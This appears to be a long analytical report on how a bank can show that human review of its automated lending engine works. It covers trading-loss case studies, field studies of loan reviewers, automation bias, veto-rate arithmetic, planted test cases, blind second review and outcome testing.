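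The bank did not place a hold on Archegos. If it had refused new positions until Archegos agreed to the new terms, each cancelled call would have made the client wait longer to add positions. Instead, delay favoured Archegos, much as a veto that expires after five days would favour Northmere's head of lending. A reasoned reply should therefore count as good evidence only if it comes with a deadline and a restriction that applies in the meantime.

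Both cases support treating changed outcomes as stronger evidence than paperwork, but two disasters cannot show how reliable that ranking is. Investigators study banks that lost billions. Other banks may have recorded hundreds of breaches, kept their positions and made money without anyone writing a report about them.

### Can a bank show that a control operated?

Several responses to the FSB's June draft make a similar complaint about AI. Shankar Siva, a governance adviser, writes that an institution could adopt every practice on the FSB's list and still be unable to show that governance was in effect for a specific decision. He distinguishes what a firm approved and documented from what actually operated. Certavixx Technologies calls this "demonstrability risk" and argues that supervisors can't readily test whether a control operated at the moment of a decision if they have only policies,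 minutes and periodic reports.

Both stand to gain from the argument, since Siva is promoting his own framework and Certavixx has its own paper on how firms should obtain such assurance. But the complaint is sound within its limits. The policy that gives Northmere's officers a veto would read the same even if the account system ignored every hold. A complete sign-off record for each held loan would provide the missing evidence.

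The two trading losses suggest that the complaint doesn't go far enough. Many of JPMorgan's controls operated, in that limits detected the breaches and reports went out on time. Credit Suisse also had records of its breaches. An examiner who asked only for proof that the controls had operated could have received plenty from both banks. It would be more useful to ask what happened after each alert, which a time-stamped log shows only if it also records the position before and after.

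Siva's more original suggestion is that firms check whether the trigger for human attention, the information the person sees and the means of stopping the system are each independent of that system. A confidence score fails this test because it is the system's assessment of itself. Northmere's low-confidence trigger therefore fails, but its trigger for first credit lines above $50,000 passes. The customer's bank statements are independent of the engine, but a summary the engine wrote would not be. The hold also passes, as long as the engine cannot open a credit line itself.

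This test would be too strict as a ban. A low-confidence trigger still catches cases that a value trigger misses, and Siva asks only that firms compensate for the dependence. Northmere's random sample partly compensates for it, because the engine doesn't affect which cases are selected. The same problem can arise with people, as it did with JPMorgan's new value-at-risk model. The office whose risk the model measured had developed it, and the lower figure it produced removed the signal that would have drawn attention to the trades.

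Certavixx also criticises the FSB's case studies for describing only successes, with no example of a breached threshold, an escalation or a kill switch in use. It would like to see one event traced from detection to repair. An examiner can do this at any bank, starting with either the accounts or the objections. At Northmere, the examiner could take 20 credit lines above $50,000 from the account system, rather than from the risk function's own list, and check whether each was cleared. This would reveal any loans that had bypassed the gate. The examiner could then take 20 objections from the officers' log and find out what happened to each loan. If all 20 were vetoes and the account system shows that 11 of the loans opened on their original terms, the examiner should ask who overruled the officers, and why.

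## Whether reviewers catch bad decisions: field studies and tests a firm can run

Northmere's records can show whether an officer cleared or vetoed a loan, but not whether the officer was right. The strongest evidence that such reviewers help comes from a mortgage bank where people, not software, proposed the loans. Studies of people reviewing a machine's advice have had mixed results, so a bank needs to test its own reviewers.

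### Mortgages that needed a risk manager's approval

*Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg 2015) reports that involving risk managers cut default rates on risky mortgages by more than half at a major European bank. The study covers about 75,000 applications from 2008 to 2011. An earlier draft (Berg 2014) explains how the process worked.

A loan officer entered the applicant's details, and software produced a rating from 1 (best) to 12 and compared the loan with the value of the property. The officer could approve most applications alone, but a risk manager had to agree to the riskier 11%. Loan officers earned more for lending more, while risk managers had a fixed salary. The managers worked from electronic copies of the documents, never spoke to borrowers, and usually decided within a day or two. They approved about 80% of the cases. One application they rejected listed the applicant's rental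 income twice.

The bank sent its riskier applications to the managers, so loans they had approved defaulted slightly more often within two years (3.18%) than loans without a review (2.81%). Comparing those rates alone would suggest that the managers made things worse, so Berg used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of a cut-off. Applicants close to the cut-off should be similar, so a sudden change in defaults there probably comes from the rule that applies on only one side.

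In May 2009 the bank began requiring a review of loans with ratings of 6 to 8 when the loan was worth 90 to 100% of the property. Loans in that range with a rating of 5 or better still needed no review.

| Period | Default rate at rating 5 | Default rate at rating 6 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2008 to April 2009 | 9.36% (no review) | 14.15% (no review) |
| May 2009 to September 2011 | 4.36% (no review) | 2.54% (review) |

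Before the change, loans rated 6 defaulted about 1.5 times as often as loans rated 5. If that ratio had continued, about 6.6% of loans rated 6 would have defaulted in the later period. The actual rate was roughly 60% lower. Berg's regression, which fits a trend on each side of the cut-off, estimates that the odds of default fell by 66%. Comparing the newly reviewed groups with all the others, before and after May 2009, gives an estimate of almost 60%.

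The design would fail if loan officers improved an applicant's rating to avoid the review. This is a real risk, since Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020), in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, found that officers paid by volume significantly manipulated ratings. Berg used the figures each officer first entered to correct for later changes. The estimated effect shrank from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points, and Berg's slides from a May 2014 talk show that the corrected estimate was only weakly statistically significant. Ratings also come in whole grades, so applicants just on either side of the cutoff are a full grade apart, and the result depends partly on the fitted trends.

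A risk manager can always reduce defaults by rejecting good borrowers along with bad ones. To check for this, Berg estimated that 15% of the rejected loans would have defaulted within two years. His published formula gives only 10% because it uses a rejection rate of one-third. With the rate of one-fifth that he reports elsewhere, the same method gives 15%. Even 10% over two years is about 5% a year. The bank expected to recover 69% of the money after a default, so it would have lost about 1.5% of the amount lent each year, more than its margin of about 1%. The rejections therefore probably saved the bank money, though nobody could observe how those loans would have performed.

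### How far the result carries over to automated lending

The effect was about the same for experienced and inexperienced loan officers, so Berg doubts that the risk managers simply knew more. He attributes the effect to opposing incentives, with loan officers looking for reasons to lend and risk managers looking for reasons to refuse. This supports having Northmere's second line review large approvals.

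However, Northmere's engine is not paid commission either. If the risk managers mainly corrected the optimism of people paid by volume, they would have less to correct in a model trained to predict defaults. The lending division could still introduce that bias, for instance by persuading the bank to lower the engine's cut-off.

Deterrence may also explain part of the effect. In his talk, Berg compared risk managers to the devil's advocate, the official who argued against proposed saints in the Catholic Church. The Church rarely rejected a candidate, because the advocate's presence was enough to make people propose suitable ones. An automated decision engine doesn't anticipate objections, so a gate on its decisions loses whatever share of the benefit came from deterrence. Berg's results don't show how large that share was.

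The estimate also applies only near the cut-off. It cannot show what would happen if Northmere sent officers its safest applications.

Berg cites earlier studies of whole banks, including Ellul and Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), that linked certain features of risk governance to better performance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis. This link is weaker evidence than the mortgage study because a cautious board might both appoint a powerful chief risk officer and avoid dangerous investments. These studies also cannot separate the effect of vetoes from that of limits, better reports or a careful culture.

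### People on top of a lending model

*Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment in car lending, compared loans underwritten by an algorithm with loans underwritten by people. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones, which are the cases a bank is most likely to send to a gate. However, the people underwrote loans in place of the algorithm, so the experiment did not test a gate, where a person reviews the algorithm's decisions.

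Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran an experiment with 428 companies that sell goods on credit. The same machine-learning system gave all of them a credit score and a recommended credit line for each customer. A randomly chosen half also got an on-screen slider to adjust the recommendation using their own knowledge. Those companies increased their departures from the machine's recommendations by 18% relative to the control group. They did not lend more in total, but made many small cuts and a few large increases.

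Over the next two months, their customers' payments and credit scores improved more than the control group's. Discretion reduced credit risk only for private firms with no public accounts and no social media presence. Where several suppliers were competing for a customer, it increased credit risk but also brought in more orders. The published version, *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020), also reports lower credit risk and higher orders overall. Two months is too short to observe most loan losses, and one of the researchers sat on the advisory board of the company that supplied the scores.

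These companies used discretion to serve their own business. A Northmere officer cannot raise a credit line or pursue a sale, so the study is better evidence about an underwriter's judgment than about a second-line veto. But it does suggest that an officer's time is better spent on a new caterer with no published accounts than on a listed company about which the engine already has plenty of data.

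*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found less benefit at a small-business lender in China. An AI model recommended whether to lend, how much and at what price, and a loan officer made the final decision after speaking to the applicant for about half an hour. On loans approved in 2024, the officers' changes reduced profit by an average of about 0.5% of the amount lent, compared with an estimate of what the AI's terms would have earned. The median effect was close to zero, and officers improved the result in 52% of cases.

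The officers did better when they used information the model lacked, such as an explanation for a lawsuit or a promise of family support. They did worse with complex applications, with borrowers they had personal ties to, and late on Fridays, possibly because they were trying to meet a weekly target. Profit was also slightly lower during peak hours and in the half hour before dinner. In July 2024 the lender began to give defaults explicit weight when it evaluated officers. After that, personal ties harmed their decisions less, but complexity and fatigue harmed them more, perhaps because the officers were trying to do a harder job.

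The study is a poor measure of a gate because it includes only loans that the officers approved, so any bad loans they stopped are missing. The lender had also brought back human review because its model was refusing too many applicants, and the model had recommended refusing 61% of the loans in the study.

In the ASU News interview *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu of Arizona State University describes a field experiment in which people and an already accurate lending algorithm did better together than either did alone. The gains came from a small number of corrections, and too much disagreement made decisions worse. Evaluators who could see the main factors behind each recommendation chose their disagreements better, though they did not disagree much more often than the others. They usually disagreed when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other. The interview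 does not give the size of the gains.

The evaluators in Lu's study mainly reduced wrongful refusals, without a significant increase in risky approvals. The companies in Costello's study similarly made their largest changes in the customer's favour. Both studies support sending contested refusals to someone who can reverse them. The case for a gate that stops bad approvals depends more on Berg's study of a bank where people proposed the loans.

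### When reviewers follow the machine

Much of the doubt about human review concerns automation bias. Ben Green argued in 2022 that people often cannot provide the oversight that government policies require of them, so the policies can make flawed software appear safe. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) reviews studies in which a system's output changed how people weighed evidence and saw their own responsibility, even though they kept the final say.

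In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model was right on 46 and wrong on 76. Seeing the model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions it got right. On the questions it got wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could easily have been chance. The questions were not about lending, but the result matters for Northmere's low-confidence trigger, which sends officers the files on which the engine is most likely to mislead them.

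The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if the correction took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Northmere's sign-off record narrows the difference in effort between clearing and vetoing a decision, because it requires a reason for both.

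Reviewers can fail to catch bad advice even when they don't defer to the machine. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a biased AI system. According to EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, participants were just as likely to follow the advice whether or not the system was programmed to be fair. An earlier EU Policy Lab account (2024) says they largely ignored the advice. The two accounts are compatible, since people who ignore good and bad advice equally often are not over-relying on it, but they are not filtering it either. Telling such reviewers to be more sceptical would make them ignore more of the good advice too.

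EthicAI, an assurance company, suggests in its response to the FSB's draft that reviewers of critical decisions form their own view before they see the AI's recommendation. This is difficult at Northmere because the gate holds only applications that the engine has approved, so officers already know its recommendation. The bank could mix in some applications that the engine refused. It could then ask officers to record a first view from the documents alone, show them the engine's main reasons, and let them revise that view. This would preserve the benefit that Lu found in seeing the reasons, but officers would have more files to review and would spend a few more minutes on each.

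### Why the veto rate proves little

A supervisor worried that officers approve everything will naturally look at how often they say no. The FSB suggests in its draft that supervisors examine override patterns for this reason, though EthicAI complains that the draft has no test for telling real from nominal oversight.

A day with no correct vetoes can be evidence that reviewers are missing many faults. Suppose Northmere's reviewers check 400 held cases a day, 2% of the cases are faulty, and the reviewers catch 60% of the faults. Each case then has a 1.2% chance (0.02 × 0.6) of being correctly blocked. The chance of no correct blocks in a day is 0.988 to the power of 400, or about 0.8%, so Northmere should expect roughly two such days a year. If the reviewers caught only 10% of the faults, the chance would be about 45%.

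The calculation assumes that faults occur independently. Fraudsters often submit applications in batches, so faults might cluster on a few days, leaving more days with none. The engine may also have improved. If only 0.5% of cases were faulty, equally good reviewers would have a 30% chance of making no correct blocks on a given day.

The total number of vetoes is much less useful, because it includes the sound cases that officers block by mistake. The table shows four possible teams, each with 400 cases a day, eight of them faulty.

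| Team | Share of faulty cases blocked | Share of sound cases blocked | Vetoes a day | Correct vetoes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive but strict | 60% | 10% | 44 | 4.8 |
| Choosing at random | 11% | 11% | 44 | 0.9 |
| Attentive and precise | 60% | 1% | 9 | 4.8 |
| Inattentive | 10% | 1% | 5 | 0.8 |

The strict team and the random team each veto 11% of their cases, but the strict team stops more than five times as many faults. The precise team stops as many faults as the strict team with a fifth of the vetoes.

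A target for vetoes would make the figure even less useful, since officers could meet it by blocking doubtful-looking customers at the end of the week. At the bank in Berg's study, the risk managers had an implicit commitment to accept a certain share of applications, which partly explains their 80% approval rate. The share of vetoes that survive an appeal is no better a measure of accuracy, because the lending division chooses which vetoes to contest.

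### Planted cases

Northmere can measure how many faults its officers catch by adding planted cases, which are invented applications with a known fault, to the ordinary queue. The fault might be a forged statement, income counted twice, or a second company with large debts. Someone outside the review team, such as internal audit, should write the cases. The account system must recognise them so that it doesn't open a credit line if an officer clears one.

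If officers catch 30 of 50 planted faults, their estimated catch rate is 60%. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval, the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the result, runs from about 46% to 72%. This is enough to conclude that the officers' catch rate is well above 18%, the rate below which no case is worth reviewing on Northmere's cost figures, but not enough to tell whether it meets a target of 65%. With 120 caught out of 200, the interval would narrow to about 53% to 67%.

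The same test gives very imprecise estimates for individuals. An officer who caught six of ten would have an interval of about 31% to 83%, so Northmere should not use the score to decide a bonus or a dismissal.

A perfect score can also mislead. Officers who catch all 12 planted sanctions matches might still miss up to 22% of such cases. Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026), in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, gives the formula for this upper limit as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) after n successes without a failure. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 299 successes in a row.

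Northmere should also plant sound applications that look odd, such as one from a business that has just changed its name. Without them, an officer who vetoed everything would get a perfect score. The tester should count a fault as caught only if the officer names it in the reason for the veto, because a veto for "weak sales" does not show that the officer noticed the forged statement.

Planted cases usually overstate officers' performance. Testers can plant only faults they have thought of, and may make them easier to spot than a real fraudster would. If all 50 arrived on one day, more than an eighth of the files would be faulty instead of one in 50, and the officers would soon get suspicious. Planting two a day for five weeks would be less noticeable. Small clues can also give a planted case away, such as an applicant whose email address is only a day old. Planted cases can also understate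 performance if the invented papers are so thin that even a careful officer could not have found the fault.

### What reviewers add to automatic checks

An officer deserves little credit for finding a fault that ordinary software would have caught. Ahmadi Achachlouei makes a similar point about AI agents that help banks validate credit models. If a bank compares an agent's work with a purely manual process, the agent gets credit for improvements that come from digital records and fixed automated tests.

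The paper proposes that a bank first set up the automated tests without any language model and measure how much they improve on manual work. The bank would then add an agent for one task and give it credit only for faults the tests had not reported. The bank would also count the agent's false alarms, unnecessary requests, and any false statements by the model's developers that the agent accepts. A missing or unusable answer would count as a failure to find the faults.

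To check the scoring, the paper uses six versions of an invented credit scorecard containing five faults. The automated tests report three of them. One of the two remaining faults is a developer's note that calls the model's default predictions acceptable, although one group of customers had 45 defaults against an expected 20. Five scripted programs, which stand in for agents with known habits, then produced the following results:

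| What the program does | Faults found, of five | Found beyond the automated tests, of two | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the ideal answers | 5 | 2 | None |
| Repeats the test results | 3 | 0 | None |
| Escalates everything | 3 | 0 | 12 unnecessary actions |
| Reports harmless differences as faults | 3 | 0 | 9 of 14 harmless differences flagged |
| Believes the developers | 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 false statements accepted |

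A simple count of faults gives all four flawed programs the same 60% effectiveness score, although none of them contributed anything. The results apply only to the scoring method, because no AI agent has taken the test. It is unknown whether one would find more faults than the automated checks do.

The same correction can change Northmere's assessment of its officers. Suppose 20 of the 50 planted applications contain bank statements in another company's name, and Northmere has since installed an automatic name check that would find them all. If the officers caught 18 of those 20 and 12 of the other 30, their overall score is still 60%, but they caught only 40% of the faults that still need a person. Ahmadi Achachlouei would add a check to the automated tests whenever a reviewer's discovery makes one possible, then measure the next round against the stronger tests. Under that rule, an officer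 who first noticed the mismatched names should get credit once, and the software should check for them from then on.

The paper also shows how hard it is to write a fair test. An early version of the test passed all 15 of its own checks even though the wording of some cases hinted at the answer. In the latest version, three reworded hints still passed all 64 checks. Northmere should therefore have someone who did not write the planted cases try to pick them out of a normal day's queue before the officers see them.

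### Blind second review

In a blind second review, another officer examines a sample of real files without knowing what the first officer decided. The sample should include both cleared and vetoed applications, because the first officer may have missed faults in some and wrongly vetoed others.

Much of the agreement between the two officers can be due to chance. If each vetoes 11% of files at random, they will agree on about 80% of them, mostly by clearing the same applications. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, measures how far agreement exceeds this chance level, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement. At that veto rate, officers who agree on 90% of files would have a kappa of only about 0.49. For its planned trial of AI agents, Ahmadi Achachlouei's paper treats a kappa below 0.60 between two human scorers as a failure.

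A firm can also use the overlap between two officers' findings to estimate how many faults both missed. Suppose each officer finds 30 genuine faults in the same large sample, and 18 of these are the same. The second officer has then found 60% of the faults that the first one found. If the second officer's 30 faults are also 60% of all the faults in the sample, the total is 50. Together the officers found 42 different faults, so they probably both missed eight.

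The estimate depends on the officers making independent mistakes. If both miss the same well-made forgeries, their findings will overlap more and the bank will underestimate how many faults they missed. With an overlap of 25, the same calculation would give a total of only 36 faults, of which the officers had found 35. A reviewer from outside the team, or one who phones the applicant's accountant instead of rereading the same documents, would be less likely to repeat the first officer's mistakes.

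Second reviews also take many hours per fault found when faults are rare. On the earlier figures for the strict team, about 0.9% of cleared files still contain a fault. Reviewing 1,000 of them would take 200 hours, and a second officer who catches 60% of faults would find about five. Reviewing 50 files with planted faults and 50 odd-looking sound files would take 20 hours. Planted cases are therefore a faster way to measure the catch rate, though second reviews are better at revealing faults that nobody thought to plant.

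### Review times

Northmere's software already records when an officer opens and decides each file. An officer who cleared an $80,000 line in 20 seconds cannot have read six months of bank statements. The bank should check the individual times as well as the average, since nine reviews of one minute and one of 111 minutes also average 12 minutes.

A long review time is weak evidence of care, because the officer may have left the file open during lunch. Some quick vetoes are reasonable, for example when the form has no signature. If officers know that their manager tracks review times, they can wait before clicking. Recording which documents each officer opened would help, though it wouldn't show whether the officer read them.

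Times are most useful when combined with the planted cases. If officers catch 65% of the faults before noon and 40% after four o'clock, Northmere could move the largest files to the morning. Chen's results make this pattern plausible, but the bank would need far more than 50 planted cases to detect it reliably.

### Loans whose outcomes nobody sees

The most natural test of a lending decision is whether the customer repays. Northmere can follow its cleared loans for two years, as Berg did, but a good result may only reflect a strong economy. Northmere also can't compare repayment on cleared and vetoed loans, because the vetoed loans were never made.

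Suppose the engine predicts that 3% of 1,000 held applications would default. Officers clear 890 of them, and about 18 of those loans (2%) default. If the forecast was right, all 1,000 would have produced 30 defaults, so about 12 of the 110 vetoed applicants (11%) would have defaulted, and the officers would appear to have chosen well. But if the forecast was too high and the true rate was 2% for the whole group, about two of the vetoed applicants would have defaulted, and the officers did no better than chance. The cleared loans default at 2% in both cases, so the firm can't tell from them whether the officers chose well.

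Vetoes reversed on appeal show some of the missing outcomes, but they aren't a representative sample, because the lending division appeals for its strongest applicants. Northmere could get a fairer sample by opening a random one in 20 of the vetoed credit lines with a $2,000 limit. At about 44 vetoes a day, that is some 550 loans a year. If 11% defaulted and the bank lost 60% of each, the test would cost around $73,000 a year before any interest earned. The board's risk committee would have to approve the exception, and the sample should exclude suspected fraud, possible sanctions matches and people whom more debt would harm. The results would be less certain for larger lines, since a customer who can repay $2,000 may not be able to repay $60,000.

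Northmere could also copy Berg's design, using the edge of the low-confidence trigger as the cut-off, because applicants cannot easily choose their score. The $50,000 trigger would be less suitable because applicants choose how much to request, and those who ask for a round number may differ from those who ask for $49,000. Berg avoided the point at which a loan equals the full value of the property partly for this reason. Better still, the bank could randomly choose which borderline cases go to an officer, so that the two groups differ only in the review.

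Either version would take a long time. Northmere would need about 2,300 opened lines in each group to have a reasonable chance of detecting a fall in defaults from 2% to 1%. If it opened 20 a day in each group, it would need 115 working days to collect them and another two years to count the defaults. It might well have replaced the engine by then.
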